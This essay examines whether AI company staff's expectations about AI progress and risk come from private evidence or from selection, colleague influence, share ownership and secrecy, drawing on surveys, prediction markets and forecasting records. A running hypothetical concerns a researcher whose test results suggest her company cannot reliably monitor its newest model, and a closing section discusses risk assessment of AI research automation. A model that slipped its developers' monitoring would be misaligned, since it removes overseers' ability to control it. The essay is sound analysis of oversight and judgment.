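The two surveys took place in August 2026 and mostly used the same questions. Park (2026) describes the methods in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a summary for a Korean programming forum. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the US adult population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments over four days and did not weight their answers. The questionnaire listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when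 AI would be technically able to do each as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would use it.

The comparison isn't perfectly even because members of the public could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip questions. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Counting them as people who did not expect a Nobel-level discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

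Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve and how much it would help them. Employed US adults thought on average that AI would be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff said 75%. Among people who used AI in their jobs, 26% of US adults and 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, and beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference.

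People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Park reports that the researchers concluded that the groups probably had similar theories of the labour market and that the difference lay in their experience of AI. Anthropic's *Economics* page also lists a companion article, *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*, whose title presents the work itself as the cause.

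Staff do have unusual experience. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that the company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson. Seeing this every day gives staff a reason to expect rapid progress.

Selection could produce the same result without any of that experience. If Anthropic had hired at random from the 43% of adults with the highest expectations of AI, about 91% of its recruits would have expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 before they started work. Applicants to an AI company plausibly come from the more optimistic half of the population on this question. Their expectations may be correct, but that would not show that they formed them at work.

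The agreement about present capabilities doesn't show why staff expect fast progress either, though it counts against the idea that they simply exaggerate everything about AI. People who already expected fast progress may have taken the job for that reason, while agreeing with everyone else about what today's models can do. Staff who had watched AI improve quickly from inside would give the same answers.

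### A survey that could separate selection from knowledge

A better survey would sample recruits before they joined. If 80% of them already gave the Nobel-level answer, selection could account for 41 of the 52 percentage points between staff and the public, leaving 11 for what happened afterwards. If the share started close to 39% and rose to 91% after they joined, selection at hiring would explain very little. Applicants who turned down offers would make a useful comparison, because they were good enough for the job but never saw the company's secrets.

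The researchers would then need to follow the same people for several years. Comparing recent recruits with long-serving staff is easier, but the result could mislead. If doubters leave sooner, long-serving staff will be more confident on average even if nobody has become more confident. People hired in different years may also differ, since someone who joined a small laboratory in 2021 probably had different motives from someone who joined shortly before its stock-market listing.

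Questioning people again after they left would help too. Former employees keep most of what they learned but no longer work with the same colleagues, and some no longer have a financial stake. If their expectations stayed the same, knowledge or selection would more likely explain them. If their expectations soon moved back towards the public's, the workplace itself probably had a large effect. However, people who leave tend to differ from people who stay.

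Even if employees' expectations rise after they join, colleagues could have persuaded them. The clearest test would compare similar employees who received access to an unreleased model at different times. If expectations jumped when people got access and stayed flat among those still waiting, private evidence would be the best explanation.

Anthropic's surveys don't have this design. A four-day poll of current staff can't record what they believed before they joined or what former staff believe now, and the September repeat covered only the public. The report's key findings compare staff with the public but don't break down staff answers by length of service. In September, 23,075 people from 146 countries also answered a shorter quiz on Anthropic's website within 48 hours of its launch. They were interested enough in AI to take the quiz, so they can serve as a rough comparison group of people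 with an interest in AI but no inside access. Nobody knows how closely they resemble job applicants.

Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. If the company tracked its employees' beliefs in the same way, starting when they applied for the job, it would learn much more than it would from another comparison with the public.

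### Where a starting belief comes from

Aumann's theorem applies only to people who start with the same probabilities, which is why an insider's earlier views matter.

The researcher began with odds of 1 to 4 on the claim that her company cannot reliably monitor its newest model, and the test results raised her probability to 71%. Suppose an outside auditor also began at 1 to 4, but has separate, reassuring evidence that halves his odds to 1 to 8, or 11%. They then tell each other only these two probabilities. Since each knows where the other started, he can work out that her evidence multiplied her odds by 10, and she can work out that his evidence halved his. Applying both factors to the starting odds, they each arrive at 10 to 8, or about 56%.

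Now suppose she already gave the claim a 50% chance of being true when she joined the company. If she is at 71% today, her evidence has multiplied her odds by only 2.5. The auditor, who knows this, moves from 11% to 24%. She moves to 56% after allowing for his evidence, so they still disagree widely even though each has fully taken the other's evidence into account. An outsider who hears an insider say "71%" therefore can't tell how strong her private evidence is without knowing what she believed before she saw any of it.

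People rarely meet the theorem's conditions, because they are not perfectly rational and seldom know each other's starting beliefs. But the theorem implies that if two honest people have shared everything they know and still disagree, they must have started with different beliefs or at least one of them must have made a mistake in reasoning.

Some people accept such differences as a matter of temperament, but the economist Robin Hanson argued that rational people can't do this unless they also disagree about where their starting beliefs came from. If a person would have had the same starting belief whether or not AI was dangerous, that belief carries no information about the danger, and she has no reason to prefer it to anyone else's. To keep it, she has to think that her belief would have changed if the facts had been different, and that other people's differing beliefs don't depend on the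 facts in the same way.

The researcher might have first come to fear AI because a university friend took her to a reading group. Her friend would have invited her whether or not AI was dangerous, so the invitation can't justify her starting belief. She may have heard good arguments there, but she can repeat those to outsiders, who can weigh them as evidence. Any part of her fear that those arguments don't support needs a justification other than the invitation.

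One simple correction, based on Hanson's argument, is for the researcher to set aside the odds she held when she joined, start with those of a thoughtful person who never wanted such a job, and then apply her evidence. If she joined at even odds, test results that multiply the odds by 10 take her to 10 to 1. An outsider who began at 1 to 4 would reach only 10 to 4. Nobody has reason to ignore the test results just because selection can distort her starting odds.

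Outsiders have to justify their starting beliefs too. An outsider might give low odds of disaster because most earlier warnings about technology did not come true, which is a reason others can examine. If she gives low odds because she has never thought about AI, she has no such reason, and the researcher has no obligation to start from her estimate.

### Unusual views that turn out to be right

An insider can reply that her view is unusual because most people haven't examined the question. Suppose a company's work is far more important than the public thinks. Of 1,000 people, 50 have studied the matter and know this, while 38 of the other 950 believe it for bad reasons. If everyone who believes it joins, 50 of the 88 recruits (57%) believe it for good reasons. If the work were unimportant, those 50 would stay away and every recruit would be mistaken. An outsider can't tell whether the company's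 work is that important just from knowing that it attracts believers.

A critic who tells an insider "of course you think that, you chose to work there" has explained how her belief might have arisen but hasn't shown that it is false. The insider still needs to say how she came to hold it. Good answers include years of research that others can read and a record of changing her mind when the evidence changed. A feeling of having understood something early is a poor answer, because people who were wrong early have the same feeling.

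Selection also affects how much a colleague's silence counts as evidence against publishing. The twenty-nine other people who have read the test results chose to join the company and stay, so they may trust the company too much. Suppose each of them makes ordinary random errors and publishes if his estimate is favourable. If publication is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, an unbiased colleague's silence divides the odds that it is good by 5.3. If he underrates publication by 0.5 because of this selection, his silence divides them by only 3. The researcher also has to correct her own estimate, because she joined and stayed too and may lean the same way.

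Outside critics choose their work too. People who think AI is mostly hype may write about that, and people who distrust technology companies may become watchdogs. In a May 2026 survey of AI use, METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group of how much AI had changed the value of their work. METR suggested that its staff may have remembered earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. It also found early signs that some of the survey's highest estimates were too high. So the staff's caution could come from knowledge, but an organisation that checks claims about AI may also attract people who doubt them.

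An outsider's own bias changes the break-even point. At V* = −1, if an outsider with ordinary errors overrates a harmful step by 0.5, an insider with halved errors can overrate it by up to 0.75 before she becomes the riskier judge. If the outsider underrates the step by 0.5, the insider becomes the riskier judge once she overrates it by more than 0.25.

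## Allowing for what working inside does to judgment

A company that hired people at random could still end up with staff who are wrong in the same direction, because people's views change after they join. New employees listen to their colleagues, acquire shares, and read documents that outsiders can't see, which makes them more confident. All of this can improve or distort their judgment, and they may not be able to tell which.

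### How colleagues' views spread

Suppose an engineer reads a worrying test log and convinces four colleagues who haven't read it that their model is unsafe. People at this company are right about such things 75% of the time, so one independent opinion multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 3. Because all five opinions rest on one person's reading of the log, a newcomer who starts at odds of 1 to 4 should multiply by 3 only once, which gives 3 to 4, or 43%. A newcomer who treats the five opinions as independent will multiply by 3 five times and arrive at about 61 to 1, or 98%.

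Groups can lose information like this even if everyone reasons perfectly. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models people trying to work out which of two situations they are in. In each period, everyone receives new private evidence, chooses an action and then sees the others' choices but not their evidence. Once the group has settled on an action, one person's evidence is rarely strong enough to outweigh the others' apparent agreement, so she goes along with them. When the others see that nobody has chosen differently, they become slightly more confident.

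In a model where nobody has any desire to conform and the evidence is normally distributed, a group of any size learns more slowly in the long run than four people who show each other their evidence. At most 4/n of the private information in a group of n people gets through to the others, which is about 13% for thirty people. All the members can keep choosing the wrong answer even when each member's own evidence, taken alone, points to the right one.

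The loss starts early. In one version, people who pooled the whole group's evidence would be right 84.1% of the time after one period and 97.7% of the time after four. In a very large group whose members see only each other's choices, almost everyone sticks with the majority's first-period choice. If the two situations were equally likely at the start, that choice is right about 79% of the time, and the group has still not improved on it after four periods.

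Colleagues can talk to each other, so the model is too pessimistic about an office where they share their evidence. People in the model also think only about the current period, and a wrong consensus eventually breaks. But people at work often learn what a colleague decided without learning why, for instance when he approves a launch or stays on a project. Harel and colleagues cite a study by Da and Huang, who found that forecasters who see earlier forecasts may neglect their own information, so early errors persist in the consensus. An employee who wants to know whether an AI model is safe will learn more by reading the log than by asking one more colleague's opinion of it.

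Google's internal prediction markets provide unusually direct evidence that opinions spread among colleagues who sit near each other. Employees used artificial money to bet on questions such as how many users Gmail would have or whether a product would be ready on time, and good bets improved their chances in a prize raffle. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) covers the bets of 1,463 people between 2005 and 2007. Because Google knew the exact position of every desk at four of its American sites, the researchers could check whether people at nearby desks made similar bets.

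A person was 12% to 20% more likely to take a given side in a trade if a colleague ten feet away had already bet that way. The similarity faded with distance, and the trades of people on different floors of one building were no more alike than those of people in different cities. Working relationships had a smaller effect than sitting nearby, and friendship had hardly any.

Google moved its American staff about every 90 days, which allowed Cowgill and colleagues to test whether neighbours agreed simply because Google seated like-minded people together. People's trades resembled those of their current neighbours and the people they had sat beside three months earlier. The agreement came after the move, since their trades hardly resembled those of people they would sit beside three months later.

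Many of the bets had little to do with people's main jobs, and about 30% of the markets were just for fun, including one on the quality of a *Star Wars* film. People may accept a neighbour's opinion more readily on such things than on their own work. We also can't tell from similar trades whether neighbours shared useful facts or only their opinions. Still, if the researcher's five supporters all sit in her corner of the office, she should count them as fewer than five independent opinions.

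### Company optimism and company shares

Google's traders were fairly accurate overall, but they overpriced good news for Google by about 10 percentage points. On questions with only two possible answers, the answer that was better for the company traded at an average price of 46% but was right only about 20% of the time. Moving from 20% to 46% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. The optimism appeared only on questions where Google's own staff could affect the outcome, such as whether a project would finish on time or an office would open, and not on questions about demand for Google's products.

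*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) used Google's records of who worked on what and found that project members and their friends were more likely than others to bet on good outcomes for the project. The draft's introduction describes their trades as neither systematically profitable nor unprofitable, but its results section reports lower returns. Experienced engineers at headquarters tended to bet the other way and made better returns. They knew the company well but had less reason to defend any particular project.

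The optimism rose and fell with Google's share price. On an ordinary good day, when the shares gained 2%, the prices of optimistic outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, and the effect soon disappeared. Some employees may have been trying to impress their managers, but they had no obvious reason to try harder on those days. Cowgill and Zitzewitz concluded that the mood of the whole company was swinging.

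Koch Industries, a conglomerate that makes basic materials, ran markets on outside events such as commodity prices, and its traders showed almost no optimism bias. The 2013 draft also reported optimism at Ford, but the abstract of the published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), mentions it only at Google, where it had essentially disappeared by the end of the study. At all three companies, employees' combined bets predicted better than the experts did, with mean squared error up to a quarter lower.

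Employees who own shares in their AI company have a more direct reason to hope that some things are true. The shares gain value if AI becomes powerful and widely used, and lose value if regulators intervene, the company has to delay its models or the public stops trusting it. Owning shares should therefore lead staff to overrate what AI will be able to do and underrate the danger from their own company's models. It also biases the researcher against publishing. If she owns shares and still favours publishing, her judgment deserves somewhat more weight, as a loyal employee's does when he turns against his employer.

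An employee can believe that AI in general is extremely dangerous and still believe that her own company is the safest one to build it. Both beliefs are compatible with a high share price. If the second is wrong, she will misjudge her employer even if she is right about the danger.

The size of the stake matters too. If publication cut the share price by 5%, someone with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 and someone with $20,000 would lose $1,000. Other people may profit from alarm, such as a former employee who now works for a rival or hopes to run a safety organisation. The Google studies link optimism to share price movements, not to how much stock each trader owned, so they don't show how much bias a given holding produces. Money can also make people hide what they think, but someone whose views it has changed may sincerely deny that it has affected her.

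### What secrecy does to listening

In late 1968, before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, Daniel Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger about the effects of secret information. Kissinger was entering government for the first time and would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above top secret. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir.

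Ellsberg told him that he would first be exhilarated, and then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects for years without knowing what officials knew. After about two weeks of feeling foolish, he would start to think that everyone without the clearances was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that secret information is often wrong and can mislead as badly as a newspaper can.

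In the meantime he would find it very hard to learn from people without clearances. Whenever one of them gave him advice, he would wonder whether they would still give it if they had seen the secret files. Ellsberg said that this is so exhausting that people give it up and stop listening. He added that an official who has to hide what he knows ends up thinking about what he wants other people to believe and stops considering what they could teach him. In *Secrets*, Ellsberg compared the secret information to the potion Circe used in Greek myth to turn shipwrecked men into swine.

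Bostrom and colleagues advised the HIV experts to imagine what outsiders would want if they knew the secret. Ellsberg's account bears on this advice because he was describing people who had to ask much the same question every day and eventually stopped.

His account is personal testimony from a memoir, in which he recalled his own speech after becoming famous for opposing official secrecy. He didn't compare officials who had clearances with those who didn't, who may also stop listening as they become more senior. But he said he had seen the effect in himself as well as in his superiors and colleagues, and people seldom invent that kind of admission.

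Experiments support one part of the story, that people overvalue information because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three on American foreign policy. Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes the researchers' description of one. Participants read two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified. Most participants thought this paper was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever one it was. In another experiment, people thought better of others' decisions when they were based on secret information.

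American intelligence agencies may have the same habit. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2023), they strongly prefer classified information to open sources, which sometimes makes their assessments less accurate.

None of these experiments tested whether people with secret information stop listening to everyone else. Participants also saw only a few documents for a short time, while someone who handles confidential files for years may learn how ordinary most of them are. Outside a laboratory, secrecy can be a reasonable sign of quality, since companies try hardest to protect what is most valuable. The bias may also affect an insider's audience. A journalist who hears that a source has seen internal documents could be more impressed than the documents deserve.

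Employees of AI companies are less isolated than officials with special clearances, because they read the same published research as everyone else and many talk to outsiders. But if their private information is worth only about two and a half months of ordinary news, as Buck estimated, an employee who ignores outsiders for a year may know less than if she had never had access to it.

### When confidence grows faster than accuracy

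Extra information can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Collins's *Additional information* describes an experiment in which horse-racing handicappers predicted the winners of ten-horse races. They started with five pieces of information about the horses and received more in stages until they had forty.

| Pieces of information | Winners they expected to pick | Winners they picked |
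|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 17% |
| 10 | 24% | 17% |
| 40 | more than 30% | 17% |

With five pieces of information, the handicappers judged their own accuracy almost perfectly. After receiving thirty-five more, they were no more accurate but expected to pick nearly twice as many winners as they did.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, also found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. They suggested that people fail to allow for how little of the extra information they can use effectively. Extra information can even do harm. In an experiment reported in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans placing real bets won less money when they knew the teams' names, but still believed that the names helped them.

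This kind of overconfidence makes an insider underestimate her own errors. If she starts from even odds and believes that her evidence has halved her random error, she will be 98% sure of a step she favours, as in the earlier calculation. But if the evidence has settled only the facts about the model, and those account for 30% of the variance, she should be only 88% sure, which makes her five times as likely to be wrong as she believes.

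Confidence doesn't always rise faster than accuracy as people learn more. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made about world events over three years. As information came in, the forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. In an older study by Stuart Oskamp, by contrast, psychologists who read more of a patient's life history became more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. The forecasters' overconfidence averaged only about 3%. An hour of training halved it over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 1%.

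Moore and colleagues worked under different conditions from Oskamp's experiment and the one with the handicappers, so their different result is not a failed replication. They tried to create good conditions for forecasting, with precise questions and regular practice. The political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier research were persistently overconfident, and they lacked prompt, clear feedback, among other things. That is a plausible reason for the difference, but Moore and colleagues varied only training and teamwork, so they didn't test it.

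If good calibration depends on feedback, an AI researcher could be well calibrated about some parts of her work and badly calibrated about others. She may find out within days whether an experiment worked, but she will probably never find out whether a disclosure she decided against would have changed the law. If she does disclose something, she can't see what would have happened if she had kept quiet.

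### What daily work teaches

Cowgill and colleagues found that new recruits at Google were the most likely to bet on good news, and that people who had been there longer were better calibrated. This is evidence that working at Google didn't mainly teach people to be optimistic, because the longest-serving employees would then have been the most optimistic. Most of the recruits had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggested that they hadn't yet learned that a company's deadlines are often goals rather than forecasts. Selection may explain some of the difference, since people who had bet badly were more likely to stop betting.

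Employees also know where their company fails repeatedly. A senior Google executive told a company-wide meeting that for six quarters in a row the company had set a goal of hiring someone to lead an important new project, and had missed it every time. Staff had expected the company to miss the goal. Their betting on it had been "extremely harsh", and the executive joked about the lack of brown-nosing. Google changed its plans for the role and filled it that quarter. An outsider who read only the list of goals could not have known that this one was so unlikely to be met.

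Agreement among colleagues can also come from shared evidence, since thirty people who all become alarmed by the same results may have read them correctly. A critic who blames office culture has to show that people who haven't seen the results are equally alarmed, or that those who have seen them were already alarmed before they did.

### Telling learning from absorption

An employee may change her mind because of evidence, or only because she has come to think as her colleagues do. The obvious test is to ask her what changed her mind. If she can name an incident, a measurement or a document, other people can judge whether it justifies the change.

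Passing this test is only weak evidence that a view was learned rather than absorbed from colleagues, because people are good at finding reasons afterwards. Suppose four in five people who learned their view can name evidence for it, and so can two in five who absorbed theirs. If the two origins were equally likely beforehand, naming evidence raises the probability that the view was learned to only 67% (a likelihood ratio of 2), and being unable to name any lowers it to 25%. Failing the test isn't conclusive either, since an engineer who has seen a system go wrong in fifty small ways may be right to distrust it without being able to list them.

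The date her view changed is harder to make up, especially if she kept her old messages. If it changed in the week she read a report, the report probably had something to do with it. If it changed after she moved to a new team, with no new evidence, that looks more like what happened between neighbouring desks at Google. But a new team may also give her access to new documents, so she has to remember what she read there too.

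Someone who studies a company from the inside also usually finds some things worse than she expected and others better. If her views on the pace of AI, her managers' honesty, rival companies and government have all moved towards those of her team, evidence probably doesn't fully explain the change. It is a good sign if she still disagrees with her closest colleagues about something important, or if someone without her access has recently persuaded her to change her mind.

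The researcher may pass these tests on one question and fail them on another. She can point to the test results as her reason for doubting that the company can monitor its model. But if her only reason for expecting regulators to act is that her colleagues expect it, and none of them has ever dealt with a regulator, she has absorbed that part of her view from them.

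## Checking the record of people who judged on private information

Intelligence analysts, company directors and AI researchers have all used private information to make judgments that others could later check against events. Some of these checks also include people who lacked the information, so they give some idea of how much it helped.

### Intelligence analysts and public forecasters

According to a popular claim, "superforecasters", members of the public with exceptional forecasting records, are 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who can read classified files. The claim first appeared in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on 1 November 2013. Ignatius attributed it to an unnamed participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The next April, New Hampshire Public Radio's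 website (2014) repeated the figure in a profile of a superforecaster who usually just did a Google search.

The figure derives from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran from the early 2010s. The intelligence agencies also ran their own prediction market on a classified network, where staff bet points on world events. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020.

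Seth Goldstein of IARPA and his colleagues compared Good Judgment's forecasts with those of the analysts' market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. They used the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, so lower is better. Good Judgment's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market scored 0.23, which makes Good Judgment's score 34.7% lower before rounding.

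That result doesn't show that superforecasters beat analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, say the winning method combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary participants. They know of no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so he can't have been reporting the final result. The claim has some indirect support, since in the following year's tournament a market of only superforecasters did about as well as the method that had beaten the analysts.

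The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The analysts traded in a market, while Good Judgment's algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) pointed out in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb Research, that the public forecasters did about as well as the analysts when they used a market too. A simple average of the public's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% could therefore come from a better way of combining forecasts. A commenter on the review added that the analysts may often have bet outside their own fields, for instance when a specialist on the Horn of Africa forecast the price of the rouble.

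Tetlock's own wording, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, fits the evidence better. He said the project as a whole had beaten a market of analysts by 25% or 30%. The like-for-like comparison suggests that, surprisingly, classified access gave the analysts no visible advantage on these questions.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, came closer to testing what secret analysis adds. They compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports, written by some of the agencies' leading experts, with forecasts from the agencies' own prediction market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities that the words implied. On average, these estimates were 0.416 away from the truth, compared with 0.302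 for the prediction market. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.5. A crowd of insiders therefore did better than the experts' agreed view, but the study didn't test how well outsiders would do.

The five readers also gave their own probabilities before and after reading each report. Their estimates became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they moved towards the report's forecast, their estimates got worse slightly more often than they got better. But when they moved away from it, their estimates improved in 32 of 37 cases. In those cases they apparently learned from the report's evidence while rejecting its conclusion.

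That is a small part of the data, and some readers saw a report months after its publication, when later events may have helped them. The psychologist David Mandel also noticed that the readers who were the best forecasters got the best forecasts out of the reports, so the reports' score depends partly on who read them. Still, the result is a reason for insiders to share their evidence as well as their conclusions, where they safely can.

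Most of these questions were about what governments and armed groups would do, so the findings are relevant to the researcher's guesses about how regulators would respond to publication, but not to her reading of the test results.

### Directors' trades and employees' savings

Share prices reflect much of what outsiders know. If people regularly beat the market when they buy shares in their own company, they probably know something that other investors don't.

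American directors and senior officers have to report trades in their own companies' shares. *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading* (Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser, 2003) analysed 558,229 of these trades from 1975 to 1996 and calculated the returns of a hypothetical fund that bought everything the insiders bought and held it for six months. The fund beat the market by 11.2% a year. About a third of that came from the kinds of shares insiders prefer, such as those of small companies. The rest, more than 6% a year, seems to come from knowing the company, and half of it arrived within a month of the trade.

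The shares that insiders sold did no worse than similar shares. People sell for many reasons, such as to buy a house or to avoid having all their money in one company, but they have fewer reasons to buy more shares in a company that already pays their salary. A purchase is therefore better evidence of what an insider believes. The study may understate the value of inside knowledge, because the law forbids trading on important unpublished information. But a Norwegian study that Jeng and colleagues cite found that insiders there earned nothing extra.

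Even a real advantage of this size leaves the odds on each trade close to even. An extra 6% a year is about 3% over six months. If a single share's return typically differs from that of similar shares by 25 percentage points over that time, the share an insider buys will beat them only about 55% of the time.

Ordinary employees seem to do worse. Shlomo Benartzi (2001) studied American pension accounts that let employees buy their employer's shares. Employees put 10.4% of their discretionary contributions into company shares at the firms whose shares had done worst over the previous ten years, and 39.7% at the firms whose shares had done best. These choices did not predict how the shares would do afterwards. The employees seem to have been following past prices, which anyone could look up. *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock* (Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Metrick, 2004), a study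 of 94,191 savers, also found that high past returns drew employees towards company shares.

Other studies count against the obvious explanation that directors have valuable information and their staff don't. Jeng and colleagues found that top executives' purchases did not earn significantly more than those of other officers and directors. Huddart and Lang (2003), in *Information distribution within firms*, looked at when more than 50,000 employees of seven companies cashed in their stock options. The shares returned 10% more in the six months after periods when few employees cashed in than in the six months after periods when many did. Junior employees' decisions predicted returns at least as well as senior employees' did, though the study didn't identify what any of them knew.

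*Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (Babenko and Sen, 2016) found the same in plans that let staff buy company shares at a discount. Companies whose lower-level employees bought the most did 10% better over the following year than those whose employees bought the least. An earlier draft, *Do non-executive employees have information?* (Babenko and Sen, 2010), also linked heavier buying to fewer later corrections of the company's accounts and a higher chance of a takeover. The link with returns was stronger at companies that few analysts followed, where there was more for staff to know that the market didn't.

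So the same kinds of employee look informed in one setting and uninformed in another. The draft suggests that the discount and the purpose of the money explain the difference. Someone deciding how much to put into a pension account may not be thinking about next year's earnings. Benartzi's test was also fairly weak, because it used a single snapshot of 142 companies. Rank appears to matter less than whether a person has seen something relevant and is using it when she decides. An employee who favours her company's shares because they have done well has access to private information but isn't using it.

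These studies give more reason to trust the judgment of groups of employees than that of any one employee. Babenko and Sen note that individual purchases are noisy and that a signal appears when thousands of them are added together. Agrawal, Hacamo and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary employees' decisions to join or leave also predict their companies' share returns, and Sheng (2025), in *Asset Pricing in the Information Age*, found that employees' stated expectations do too. If many people are leaving an AI company's safety team, an outsider should probably pay more attention to that than to one resignation letter.

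### Forecasts of AI progress

No study seems to have given AI company staff and outsiders the same dated questions several years ago and since scored both groups. Anthropic's surveys included the same questions for both groups, but with a 2030 deadline. The evidence so far comes from outsiders' forecasting tournaments and insiders' public predictions, so the comparison is rough.

Outsiders have often predicted much slower AI progress than occurred. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

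The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. The experts also did badly, but they gave the result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so knowledge of the field helped. Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI until early 2021, gave 8% in a public bet about the same question, so his time at OpenAI had not put him ahead of the other experts.

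Alexander Wei's case is a reason not to treat insiders and outsiders as different kinds of people. As a doctoral student in 2021, he predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By July 2025 he was a researcher at OpenAI, and that month he announced the company's gold-medal result.

Insiders have done best on narrow questions about their own models. Before OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, its researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text. They based the prediction on models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Outsiders lacked the data to make that forecast with the same confidence.

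They have done worse when predicting how soon the world would change. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In October he said this had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. But that month Google, which had more AI tools than almost any other employer, put its own figure at nearly half. His forecast was roughly right for Anthropic, where he could see what was happening, but too fast for the industry. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016, when he was working part-time at Google. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. Radiologists were still in short supply in 2025, and Hinton said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

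Some insiders have overestimated how quickly the technology itself would advance. In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year, but it wasn't. Chief executives have products to sell and money to raise, so their predictions may differ from what their researchers privately expect.

The latest evidence favours the insiders. METR's November 2026 assessment supported what Anthropic's staff had been saying about the pace of research, and it surprised some well-informed outsiders. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That period had not ended by early December 2026.

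Insiders can claim a better record than most outsiders at predicting how capable the next models will be. But an outsider with no private information would also have beaten most other outsiders by assuming that benchmark scores would keep rising quickly. The insiders' record is much weaker evidence that they can predict how quickly employers, hospitals or governments will respond.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

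People can be badly wrong about their own work, even though they have more private information about it than about anything else. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on those projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The likely range for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts the developers' belief that AI had saved them time. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

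METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, and its early results, published in February 2026, did not show the slowdown. Ten of the original developers were about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits were about 4% faster, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers declined to take part, or held back some of their tasks, to avoid having to work without AI. Those refusals may be better evidence about the tools than the developers' estimates were.

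The second study doesn't overturn the first one's finding about self-assessment. A developer using AI sees code appear quickly and may not notice the time she spends checking it, correcting it and waiting. She also never sees how long the same task would have taken her without it. An employee who concludes from her own working day that AI is transforming her company's research has the same problem.

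Staff impressions can also reassure people too easily. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. In a review published that May, METR concluded that the survey was little evidence either way about the overall risk. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic framed the questions. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results.

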